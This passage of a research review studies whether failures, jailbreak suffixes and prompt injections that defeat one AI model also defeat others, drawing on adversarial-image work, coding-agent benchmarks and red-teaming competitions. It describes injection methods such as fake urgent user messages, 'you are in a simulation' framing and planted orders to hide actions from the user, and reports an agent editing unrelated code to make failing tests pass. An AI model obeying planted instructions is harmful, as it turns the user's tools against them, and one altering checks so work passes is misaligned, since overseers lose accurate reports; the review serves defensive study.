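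Gradient alignment does not fully explain transfer. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles to each other, so the formula predicts almost no transfer. But a single large step along one network's gradient made the others mislabel 75% to 93% of photographs. The formula assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate along the whole step, which is doubtful for steps that large. Gradients with a cosine near zero can also agree more than chance, since two unrelated directions in a picture with 150,000 colour values typically have a cosine of only about 0.003.

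### Why networks would share a weakness at all

Close boundaries and aligned gradients describe the overlap but don't explain why separately trained networks have it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces it to the training data. The paper defines a feature as any number computed from a picture. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) over pictures x is above zero, which means it helps predict the class. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each picture. Some features are useful but not robust. They are real patterns that predict the label, but people cannot see them. Networks learn them because training rewards accuracy, and an attacker can then reverse them with tiny changes.

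The main experiment by Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial alterations contain such patterns. They slightly altered a photograph of a dog, for example, so that an ordinary network labelled it "cat", and filed it under "cat". They did this to every photograph in a training set of small images in ten categories, then trained a new network on the altered set. Nearly every label in that set looks wrong to a person, but the new network correctly labelled 63.3% of unaltered photographs. Guessing would score about 10%, and a normally trained network scores 95.3%.

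That version used random wrong labels, so faint traces of visible features could have helped the network a little. In a second version, every category had a fixed wrong label. All dogs, for example, were labelled cats, so a network that relied on visible features would call real dogs cats. The new network still labelled 43.7% of real photographs correctly. It could have learned this only from the alterations, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs.

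This explanation also predicts which networks will share failures. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on photographs altered to fool a ResNet-50. The better a design learned from these photographs, the more often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of that design. With only five designs, the evidence is limited, but it links transfer to a cause and not just to a similarity in geometry.

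Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. They cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that do not transfer and found that a network cannot learn to classify from them, as one would expect if no useful pattern lay behind these failures. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) disputes a different part of the account, arguing that the fragile features rest on the same underlying patterns as the robust ones and so may be less alien than they look. On either account, models would share failures because they learn patterns that are useful for classifying the data.

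### When two models fail on the same input

When the same adversarial image fools two models, they give the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Goodfellow and his co-authors took images designed to fool one digit network and showed them to two simpler classifiers. Among the images that the network and a nearly linear classifier both misread, the two gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a classifier that responds only to images close to a stored pattern, the figure was 54.3%. It would be about 11% if wrong answers were spread evenly over the nine other digits. On ImageNet, where each image has 999 possible wrong labels, Liu's team found 13% to 40% agreement between different networks.

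If two networks give the same wrong answer far more often than chance would predict, that is better evidence of a common cause than the fact that both failed. But chance agreement can be higher than it seems. Goodfellow and his co-authors gave a digit-recognition network images of pure noise. Of the images it mistook for digits, it classified 45.3% as 5s and none as 8s. Two networks with that bias would agree at least a fifth of the time by chance. Different wrong answers can also have a common cause, because an alteration might remove the same evidence for the right answer from both networks and leave each with its own second choice.

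Tramèr and colleagues built a case in which two models fail on the same input for unrelated reasons. They took images of 3s and 7s and changed two centre pixels so that their signs matched on every 7 and differed on every 3. A linear classifier cannot use this pattern, because neither pixel predicts the digit by itself. A quadratic classifier can multiply the pixels together, so it can rely on the pattern alone. Before the change, adversarial examples transferred between the two classifiers more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, each classifier was still easy to fool, but the alteration that fooled one did not fool the other, so fooling both required making both alterations to the same image.

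Someone who saw only the doubly altered image would conclude that the classifiers share a weakness. The same could happen with the wholesaler's agents if the customer list is cut off at 50 rows and also mixes dollars with euros. One agent might fetch every page but add the currencies together, while the other converts the currencies but never fetches page two. Both totals would be wrong, but for different reasons. A search for configurations that break two agents at once could easily produce such combinations. Liu's test avoids much of this problem because the search did not use the fifth network.

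### Suffixes that make language models comply

Language models take words as input instead of pixels, so an attacker cannot make invisible changes to every part of the input. An attacker can instead add a suffix, a short and usually meaningless string at the end of a harmful request that gets the model to comply when it would otherwise refuse. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied suffixes generated by Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a search method from Zou and colleagues (2023). For each of four models, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 per model. They used a larger model to classify whether each attack worked, and its labels matched those of human reviewers in 98.65% of the cases the reviewers checked.

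Transfer was uneven even within one model. Some requests succeeded with many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. Some suffixes failed on the request they were designed for but worked on others. Similarity of meaning between two requests explained at most 4.8% of the variation in whether a suffix transferred from one to the other. Adding the identities of the requests and suffixes to the statistical model raised the share explained to between 61% and 79%. Much of this transfer therefore reflects easy requests and strong suffixes, much as differences in input difficulty made separately written programs fail together.

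Suffixes designed against Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than suffixes designed against Qwen worked on Llama. Ball and colleagues describe Llama as the more aligned of the two. A suffix that overcomes stronger resistance may be more powerful in general, but Qwen may also be an easier target. Suffixes also transferred between requests more within Qwen than within any of the other three models. Ball and colleagues excluded requests that succeeded without a suffix, but that removes only part of the difference in base rates.

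They also looked inside the models for a mechanism. A model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers. Earlier researchers subtracted the average list for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones and named the result the refusal direction. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often. Suffixes transferred better if they pushed the model further away from this direction, and it was easier to get models to comply with requests that activated it only weakly.

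This comes closer to describing a shared mechanism than a transfer rate can, because it identifies something inside each model that a suffix has to overcome. It doesn't explain why the same string pushes two separately trained models the same way. The four models are also small (1 billion to 13 billion weights) and at least two years old, so the figures may not hold for the models behind current agents.

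### What carries over to agents

The explanation that different models learn the same useful but fragile features fits agents well. An agent that adds up whatever a tool returns gets the right total whenever the list is complete, which is most of the time. Training that rewards correct totals would therefore tend to reward this habit at any company, and all of the companies' models would then fail when a tool silently cuts off the list. The image experiments make this plausible, but they do not show that agents acquire their habits this way.

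Agent configurations are discrete (a tool returns 50 rows or 51, for example), but that alone doesn't prevent transfer. Suffixes are discrete too, and so is the malware data that Tramèr's team used, which describes each app by 1,000 yes-or-no features. Switching fewer than ten of these features on average, without reference to any particular model, cut accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear classifier and 72% for a neural network.

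A bigger difference is that changing an agent's environment can change what the agent should do, whereas a panda with altered pixels is still a panda. If a tool returns 50 customers instead of 340, the agent needs to behave differently, and other changes may make the task impossible. Researchers who study agents therefore have to consider task difficulty and defective tests, which image researchers could mostly ignore. Truncated lists are also common, whereas Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial images almost never occur naturally.

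An agent also works over many steps, whereas a classifier receives its whole input at once. Two agents in the same configuration choose their own actions, so they may soon be looking at different things. If the target looks up customers one at a time, it never sees the truncated list, and it would get the total right even if it had the same tendency to treat incomplete lists as complete. Randomness in the runs adds to these differences.

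Most searches against agents, including ProbeAgent's, do not use gradients, so testers usually can't measure gradient alignment and have to estimate the overlap from counts of failures. But searching without gradients may also produce tasks that are more likely to break other agents. A task built around a suspected condition, such as silent truncation, may transfer better because it depends less on the details of the source agent. In this respect it is more like the alteration that Tramèr's team derived from average digits than like one tuned to a single network's gradient.

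## Do tasks that defeat one model defeat other models?

Agents often fail without anyone attacking them, as the wholesaler's agent does. The cleanest way to see whether such failures transfer between models is to give many models the same tasks in the same scaffold, as Cuadron and Gupta (2026) did with ten models from four companies in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*.

### Ten models on the same chains of requests

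Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 coding requests, built from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request is for a change that the project's developers once made. The agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it produced for the previous request. Hidden tests check the result, but the agent never learns whether it passed. It completes a chain if the final code passes all the chain's tests.

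On their first attempts, the models completed between 38% (Claude Opus 4.8) and 67% (Claude Opus 5.5) of the chains. All ten failed the same 44 of the 280 chains (16%) and completed the same 46 (also 16%). If each model failed independently at its own rate, the chance of all ten failing a given chain would be the product of their failure rates, about 0.00075, or 0.2 chains in 280. The same calculation with success rates gives 0.3 chains that all ten complete.

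The gap between 44 and 0.2 exaggerates the overlap, because even a moderate tendency to fail together produces a large gap when ten failure rates are multiplied. Comparing pairs of models gives a better sense of the overlap. The published counts imply that a target model failed, on average, 72% of the chains that a source model had failed, compared with 49% of all chains. The table gives four examples.

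| Source | Target | Transfer rate | Target's base failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3 | 81% | 55% |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 33% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GLM-5.3-Flash | 70% | 49% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% | 51% |

As with Knight and Leveson's programs, whether failures transfer depends on the direction. A weaker model also fails most of the tasks that the strongest model fails, but the reverse is not true. GPT-6 Astra's failures transferred more to another OpenAI model than to a Chinese model of about the same strength.

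Cuadron and Gupta conclude that a stronger model completes more of the same requests, not different ones. Their counts mostly support this. Kimi K3 completed 18 of the 93 chains that Opus 5.5 failed. It would have completed none of them if it could complete only chains that Opus 5.5 also completes, and about 42 if the two models' results were unrelated. But GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3-Flash each completed 143 chains, and on 82 chains only one of them succeeded, so models of equal strength can still fail on different chains.

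Some of those 82 differences are due to chance. Cuadron and Gupta gave every model eight attempts at every chain. GLM-5.3-Flash completed 51% of chains on an average attempt and 78% at least once, so its result changed between attempts on more than a quarter of the chains. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent. It failed 47% of its attempts and failed 36% of the chains all eight times. At least 77% of its failed attempts were therefore on chains it never completed, so its replay rate is at least 77%.

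Selecting the chains that GPT-6 Astra failed raises its own failure rate by at least 30 percentage points (from 47% to 77%) and GLM-5.3-Flash's by 21 (from 49% to 70%). Normalised transfer, the ratio of the second increase to the first, is therefore at most about 0.7, so GPT-6 Astra probably has some repeatable failures that GLM-5.3-Flash does not share.

Coding agents also tend to get the same result when they repeat a task. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) found that, in four collections of coding-agent runs, differences between tasks accounted for at least 71% of the variance in outcomes, and differences between attempts at the same task accounted for the rest. At 71%, an agent that fails half of its tasks would fail again on about 86% of its repeat attempts at tasks it had failed.

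When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures fell on the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with 5.4% if the positions were independent, so the difficulty seems to lie in particular requests. Failing the same chain would be weaker evidence of a shared difficulty, because a single request can make a chain fail and two models could fail it for unrelated reasons.

### What makes those requests hard

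Few of the requests were impossible, so defective tests are unlikely to be the main cause of this pattern. The models failed 4,787 requests on their first attempts, and another model or another attempt passed 4,614 of them. The developers' own code also passes every hidden test.

A task can be unfair even when it is possible. Cuadron and Gupta had a model rerun 1,733 doubtful failures, and it attributed 795 of them, a sixth of all failures, to tests that were stricter than the instructions or conflicted with them. An agent can pass such a test by guessing the missing requirement, but the test can still make several models fail together. The labels are rough, since two model judges in an earlier check chose the same label for only 55% of failures.

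Of the 44 chains that no model completed on its first attempt, at least one model completed 25 within eight attempts. None of the ten models completed the other 19 in eight attempts each. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), another benchmark of long coding tasks, has a larger share that no model solved, 38 of 69. This is weaker evidence than it appears that models fail on the same tasks, because success was rare. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. Five models with that success rate would leave about a fifth of the tasks unsolved even if their successes were independent.

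On BOBA-Bench, the most common first failure for all ten models was breaking something that already worked, usually something requested earlier in the same chain. The agents no longer had the earlier conversation and had never seen the hidden tests, so missing information partly explains why the models failed in the same way, as in the silent version of Zhao and colleagues' reservation task. However, the agents could still read the code and the project's history.

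Cuadron and Gupta trace two of these failures. In one chain, the model has to write three labels that programmers can attach to a function to turn it into a command, and in the next request it has to make the labels work together on one function. GPT-5.6 rewrote two of the labels in a way that left them with no effect when used alone, which broke two tests from the earlier request. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 failed the same two tests, and Opus 4.8 did so in all eight of its attempts. The other five models passed.

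In the other chain, Claude Fable 5 found that two of the project's old tests were failing and changed code unrelated to its request to make them pass. The tests were out of date, and the change broke behaviour that earlier requests had specified. The other nine models passed this request on their first attempts, and Fable 5 passed it in five of its eight attempts. If Fable 5 had also failed the request about labels, a search for tasks that defeat it could have collected both requests, but only the one about labels would have transferred to many other models. Cuadron and Gupta chose the two cases for clarity, so the cases don't show how common each kind is.

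### Why ProbeAgent found few shared failures

Huang and colleagues seem at first to have found the opposite. They grouped the failures from ProbeAgent's 22 pairings of model and scaffold by cause. Only 27 of the 565 groups contained failures from more than one pairing, and only five from three or more.

Closely related model-scaffold pairings overlapped more often. Four of the nine pairs that differed only in scaffold or model variant shared at least one group, compared with 26 of the 181 other pairs (14%). Nine pairs is a small sample, and the pairs are not independent because the same pairings appear in several of them.

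The count of 27 depends heavily on how finely Huang and colleagues divided the failures. Their method has a setting for how distinct a group must be from the failures outside it. A stricter setting split the same failures into 659 groups, of which 13 were shared. In a smaller set of 961 failures, the strictest setting left no shared groups. Removing the requirement produced only 23 groups, one of which held 650 failures.

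The groups in the main analysis are narrow. A simpler scheme with eight categories put 264 failures under "incomplete work", and ProbeAgent divided these among 163 groups. Of the 565 groups in total, 361 contain only one failure, so they can't span two agents. Of the other 204, 13% are shared between agents.

Each search also adapted its tasks to its own agent, so a weakness that two agents share may not have shown up in both.

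Small samples make such misses more likely. Suppose two agents have the same 200 weaknesses, and the search against each finds 20 of them at random. On average, the two lists will share only 20 × 20 / 200 = 2 weaknesses. Some of the real lists were even shorter. The search against GLM-5.2, for example, recorded only 11 failures. BOBA-Bench avoids this problem because it gives every model the same requests and counts any failure, whatever the cause.

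Failures overlapped more in the pilot, where every agent attempted the same 20 tasks and half of the tasks defeated every agent. Huang and colleagues then ran 18 matched trials of each model-scaffold pairing on some of the other tasks. Failure rates ranged from 22.2% for Kimi K3 to 94.4% for GPT-5.4-nano, both in the same scaffold.

So a task that a small model nearly always fails may be fairly easy for a stronger one. But the range is weak evidence about tasks in general, because Huang and colleagues picked tasks on which agents' results differed. The numbers are also imprecise. The 95% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 9% to 45%, and 16 of the 18 trials came from three tasks.

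### Do models that fail together make the same mistake?

Multiple-choice results, unlike pass-or-fail results, can show whether two models made the same mistake, because they record which wrong answer each model chose. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This rate doesn't rise simply because more models fail on harder questions.

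On a leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, pairs of models agreed on 60% of their joint errors, compared with 33% if they chose among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options, they agreed on 42.3%, compared with 12.7%. The usual correction for chance is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It gives 0.40 for the first leaderboard and 0.34 for the second.

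Models from the same company agreed more, but only by 2.2 percentage points on the first leaderboard. Agreement was about 5.5 points higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy.

Random choice is too low a baseline for agreement between models if they are more likely to pick some wrong answers than others. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 ten-option questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen among the nine wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, with the questions spread fairly evenly over that range. All 37 models chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did on six others.

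The questions near 23% seem to be hard for the models, since they failed together but chose different options. On the questions near 100%, the models seem to share an error. Those questions could also have a wrong answer key, which would make every model that answers correctly appear to make the same mistake.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) starts from an older measure called error consistency, which applies the same correction for chance to the share of questions that two models both get right or both get wrong. Two models with 90% accuracy would have the same result on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). On BOBA-Bench, GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3-Flash had the same result on 71% of chains, compared with 50% expected by chance, which gives an error consistency of 0.41. Error consistency was 0.80 for GPT-6 Astra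 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement, so Goel and colleagues built a measure called CAPA to avoid this. For each question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities the two models give to each option and adds up the products, which gives the chance that both models would choose the same answer. It then averages this chance over all questions and corrects for the agreement expected from the models' accuracies.

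Measured by CAPA, models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. However, CAPA does not fully separate shared difficulty from shared errors, because a pair of models also scores higher if both get the same easy questions right. It also assumes that wrong answers would be spread evenly by chance, so a wrong answer that attracts both models raises the score.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for tempting answers using the other models in their study. They gave 38 models questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. Among the cases where at least one of two models was wrong, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. If the models are wrong with probabilities p and q, the share expected by chance is

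h × pq / (p + q − pq)

where h is how often two wrong answers from other models to the same question match. The fraction is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and h is one half, for example, the expected share is 0.5 × 0.04 / 0.36, or about 5.6%.

After this correction, average agreement was still above chance, ranging from 0.17 for the pairs of models with the most similar writing patterns to 0.09 for the least similar pairs. Tieman and Markou judged similarity by compressing the models' answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts, so a tester might be able to use ordinary text to choose target models that fail more independently. These figures include cases where only one model was wrong, so they are not directly comparable with those of Kim and colleagues. They also still don't separate cases where both models were wrong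 from cases where both chose the same wrong answer.

If a model checks the answers, it can also miss a failure because it makes the same mistake as the model being tested. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama was more accurate. A study of transfer that relies on such a judge could miss the errors that models most often share.

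Most of the overlap between models therefore seems to come from shared difficulty, and a sizeable minority of joint failures from the same specific error. In the multiple-choice data, the chance-corrected agreement of 0.34 to 0.40 suggests that somewhat over a third of joint errors reflect more than random choice, and tempting wrong answers account for part of that. It is uncertain whether coding agents have a similar split. The 44.6% figure from Cuadron and Gupta records where models first failed, but two models can fail the same request in different ways. The records of every run are public, so other researchers could count how often models that fail the same request also fail the same tests.

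When agents give the same wrong answer, it can be stronger evidence of a common error than when models choose the same wrong multiple-choice option, because agents have many more possible wrong answers to give. Three agents in AgentCheck gave the same outdated figure for India's population, which is very unlikely to have happened by chance. If two of the wholesaler's agents report the same wrong total to the cent, they have almost certainly both added up the same 50 balances.

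## Does misleading or hostile content that fools one model fool others?

Agents can also fail because someone has planted false information or instructions in the emails, files or web pages they read. Instructions planted to redirect an agent are called a prompt injection. For example, the notes on one of the wholesaler's customers might include a line telling the agent to email the whole customer list to a stranger. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that cause the harmful outcome.

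### A competition to hijack 13 models

The most detailed evidence on transfer comes from a public competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with several AI developers and government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 models in 41 scenarios. Eighteen scenarios involved tools such as email, 15 involved coding, and eight involved operating a computer through its screen.

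In each scenario, participants controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as the body of a marketing email. They tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action, such as marking an urgent email as read. In most scenarios, the agent's reply also had to hide the action from the user. Participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

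To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on all 13 models and on two more, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that doesn't reason before it answers. They didn't run the computer-use attacks on models that can't process images. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL, the highest rate, and 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, the lowest.

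These totals include attacks taken from the target model itself, which matters most for Opus. About 67 attacks (2.5%) worked on Opus, and at least 22 of them had already broken it in the competition. At most 1.7% of the attacks taken from other models worked on it.

The results depended heavily on which model an attack had first broken.

| Source of the attacks | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
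|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun on the source) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

The top row rests on only 44 attacks, so a measured rate of 44% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 59%. Even so, the selection clearly matters. In the competition, no more than 8.5% of attempts succeeded against any model, though those attempts included early drafts. A fairer comparison is with the whole collection of attacks that had already worked on some model, 53% of which worked on Qwen3 VL. Even if Opus's attacks reached the top rate of 81% on Qwen, they would be only about one and a half times as likely to work as the collection overall.

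Many attacks also failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the model they had originally fooled. Reruns succeeded at least 50% of the time on the Claude and GPT models, about the same as on weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 VL. If the rate for Opus is near 50%, the attacks that fooled it work more reliably on some other models than on Opus.

One group of 63 nearly identical attacks broke nine models across 21 scenarios. One participant wrote all 63, telling the agent that it was inside a simulation and presenting the planted instructions as the simulation's controls. Dziemian and colleagues interpret the attacks' success as a sign of a weakness in how language models learn to follow instructions. But each attack counts for one model in one scenario, so the 63 attacks cover at most a third of the 189 possible combinations. The participant could also have adjusted the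 wording for each model.

Dziemian and colleagues warn that such reuse may also inflate the transfer shown in the table, since participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another. If an attack that broke Opus started as an attack on a weaker model, it is no surprise that it still works on the weaker model. Effort was also uneven, with the 50 most active people accounting for about 88% of the activity.

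### Do attacks on robust models exploit deeper weaknesses?

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses, while attacks on vulnerable models often rely on simpler tricks. Dziemian (2026) goes further in a Gray Swan post, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, writing that attackers who crack the most robust model "likely crack everything". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, is more cautious. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks transfer better from robust models to weak ones, but does not attribute this to deeper weaknesses.

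At most 44% of Opus's attacks work on every other model, because only 44% work on the most resistant of them. Saying that a single attack works on "everything" is therefore too strong, though an attacker with several such attacks would have better odds.

The difference between the two directions also has a simpler explanation. Suppose each attack has a strength s, each model has a resistance r, and only the difference between them matters:

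P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(r − s))

An attack whose strength equals the model's resistance works half the time. Here, attacks differ only in strength, so the ones that break robust models don't exploit a special kind of weakness. For example, a robust model might have resistance 4 and a weak model resistance 1, with equal numbers of attacks at strengths 0, 2 and 4.

| Attack strength | Works on the robust model | Works on the weak model | Works on both |
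|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 26.9% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 73.1% | 8.7% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 47.6% |
| Average | 21.2% | 65.1% | 18.9% |

Of the attacks that break the robust model, 89% (18.9 / 21.2) also break the weak one, but only 29% (18.9 / 65.1) of those that break the weak model also break the robust one. Attacks of strength 4 make up 78% of those that break the robust model, compared with 49% of those that break the weak model.

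Transfer rates would differ between the two directions even if an attack's success on one model were independent of its success on the other. Each transfer rate would then equal the target model's base rate, which is 65% for the weak model and 21% for the robust one.

In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the same 630 prompt injections on six models, using copies of websites such as Gmail and LinkedIn. They counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked a planted button or link. GPT-5 fell for 80 of the attacks and Claude Sonnet 3.7 for 128, including 72 that fooled both. Those 72 are 90% of GPT-5's failures and 56% of Claude's, so attacks seem to transfer much more reliably from GPT-5 to Claude than from Claude to GPT-5.

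The two models shared 72 failures, far more than the 16 or so expected if they had failed independently. Some of the extra overlap comes from the form of the attack. Buttons worked much better than links, and accounted for 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures and 113 of Claude's 128. If half of the attacks used buttons and the models failed independently within each form, they would share about 28 failures, which leaves most of the 72 unexplained. The 18 tasks and the places where the text appeared probably differed in difficulty too, which could explain some of the rest.

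Attacks can also transfer widely from a model that isn't particularly robust, such as Llama 4 Maverick, another of the six models. It fell for only 17% of the attacks, but it also completed only 22% of ordinary tasks, so it may often have failed before the attack could work. Yet the attacks that broke it worked on the other models 57% to 78% of the time, about as often as those that broke Claude. A model that falls for few attacks can therefore look like a source of powerful ones, whatever the reason it falls for so few.

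The choice of scenarios may have had a similar effect in the competition. In the two main rounds, participants broke Opus in only 13 of 37 scenarios but broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. If any agent is easy to hijack in those 13 scenarios, the attacks that broke Opus would transfer well because the scenarios were easy. Comparing them with attacks on other models in the same 13 scenarios would show whether the choice of scenarios explains how well they transfer.

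### What a single scale of strength can't explain

If only an attack's strength and a model's resistance mattered, a less resistant model would be more likely to fall for every attack, so any set of attacks run on the same models would rank them in the same order, apart from chance. Those two factors would not explain a reversal in the matrix, for example if attacks from GPT-5 worked better on model X than on model Y, while attacks from Grok 4 worked better on Y than on X. If attacks in these reversals worked better on models from the same company as their source, that would be good evidence that the company's models share a weakness.

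The published description of the matrix doesn't establish such a pattern. Among attacks transferred from other models, only those from Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more than 10% of the time on Opus 4.5, which might reflect a weakness common to Claude models. But Sonnet was also among the most resistant models, so attacks that worked on it should be strong anyway.

Which type of scenario is easier to attack may depend on the model. During the competition, attacks across all models succeeded less often in computer-use scenarios (3.1%) than in tool-use scenarios (4.8%), but attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded more often in computer use (16.2%) than in tool use (8.9%). Gemini also ranked as the weakest model in the competition but fell for fewer of the rerun attacks (45%) than Qwen3 VL or Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Participants chose what to attack and how hard to try, so these differences may not come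 from the models alone.

*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has clearer evidence, although it doesn't transfer attacks from one model to another. It ran seven models on 87 long tasks and presented the planted instructions in six ways. One type of attack poses as an urgent message from the user, and another presents the harmful action as a requirement the agent still has to meet. Against GPT-4.1, the fake message succeeded 71% of the time and the fake requirement 30%. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 23% and 63%.

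This result cannot occur if each type of attack has the same strength against every model. For the formula to match the average rates, the fake message would have to be 1.7 units stronger than the fake requirement for GPT-4.1 and 1.7 units weaker for Gemini. The two models have different weak points, and a search for fake messages that break GPT-4.1 would find many that don't break Gemini.

The oldest type of attack, a plain order to ignore earlier instructions, succeeded no more than 12% of the time on any of the seven models. This may be because developers have trained their models against it, in which case the models would share this resistance as well.

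Similarity between models also affects transfer. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They gave 10,329 jailbreaks to 20 open models, took ten answers to each, and measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted whether it would work on another. They also measured the similarity of two models by whether both represented the same ordinary prompts as close to each other.

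A jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were more similar. Some dissimilar pairs also had high transfer, but no very similar pair had low transfer. To test whether similarity was the cause, Angell and colleagues trained a source model to imitate a target's answers to harmless prompts. This made the two models more similar, and jailbreaks then transferred better from the source to the target. The result supports the view that transfer depends partly on something the models share, not only on the strength of the attack. However, the study tested single answers from small and medium-sized models, so the result may not apply to agents that work over many steps.

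### One false search result

False information can mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested this with four invented worlds containing 15,476 articles, so that models couldn't answer questions from memory. Shah and Ozgur asked six OpenAI models 587 questions, ten times each, under two conditions. In one, the search tool worked normally, and in the other, the first search also returned a false article at the top of the results.

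Shah and Ozgur did not search for articles that fooled a particular model, so the study has no source or target model. They tested every model under the same condition, and each model's error rate with normal search serves as its base failure rate.

GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%, o1's from 39.0% to 8.4%, and GPT-4o's from 27.2% to 3.8%. GPT-5 lost the most percentage points, but GPT-4o lost the largest share of its correct answers (86%) and o3 the smallest (65%). The task was still possible, since people using the same search tool correctly answered 98% of a sample of 50 questions without the false article and 93% with it.

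So all four models are vulnerable to this condition, but possibly for different reasons. One question asks for the maximum fine under an invented law. The correct answer is $2.5 million, and the false article gives $8.7 million. In Shah and Ozgur's example, GPT-4o reads the false article, stops searching and reports $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 reads five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still reports $8.7 million. Training GPT-4o to read more sources might fix its error, but GPT-5 would need to weigh conflicting sources better.

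The other two models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost no questions correctly even with normal search, so their results can't show whether the false article would fool them. All six models come from one company, and GPT-5 generated the invented worlds. The study therefore shows how common the vulnerability was among that company's models, and other companies' models would need the same test to show how far it extends.

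### Poisoned evidence and citation traps

*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models from several companies on two kinds of deception. Its system, Potemkin, alters what an agent's tools return before the agent sees it. In the first test, the agent judges whether a claim is true using ten retrieved passages, of which one, three or five are false. In the second, the agent follows references between academic papers, some of which are fakes that cite each other in a loop.

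The main experiments used five older models. With no false passages, 7.9% of the agents' verdicts were wrong. The error rate rose to 40.2% with one false passage in ten, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five. The table gives each model's error rate with five false passages and the share of runs in which it entered a citation trap.

| Model | Wrong verdicts | Entered the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
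| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that resistance to false passages and resistance to traps don't predict each other. False passages change what the agent believes, while traps change where it goes next. An agent can follow fake references in a circle without believing anything in the papers. The wording of the passages best predicted wrong verdicts, while the pattern of tool calls best predicted whether an agent got trapped. When they trained a statistical model to predict the success of one deception and tested it on the other, it did little better than chance, scoring 0.55 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

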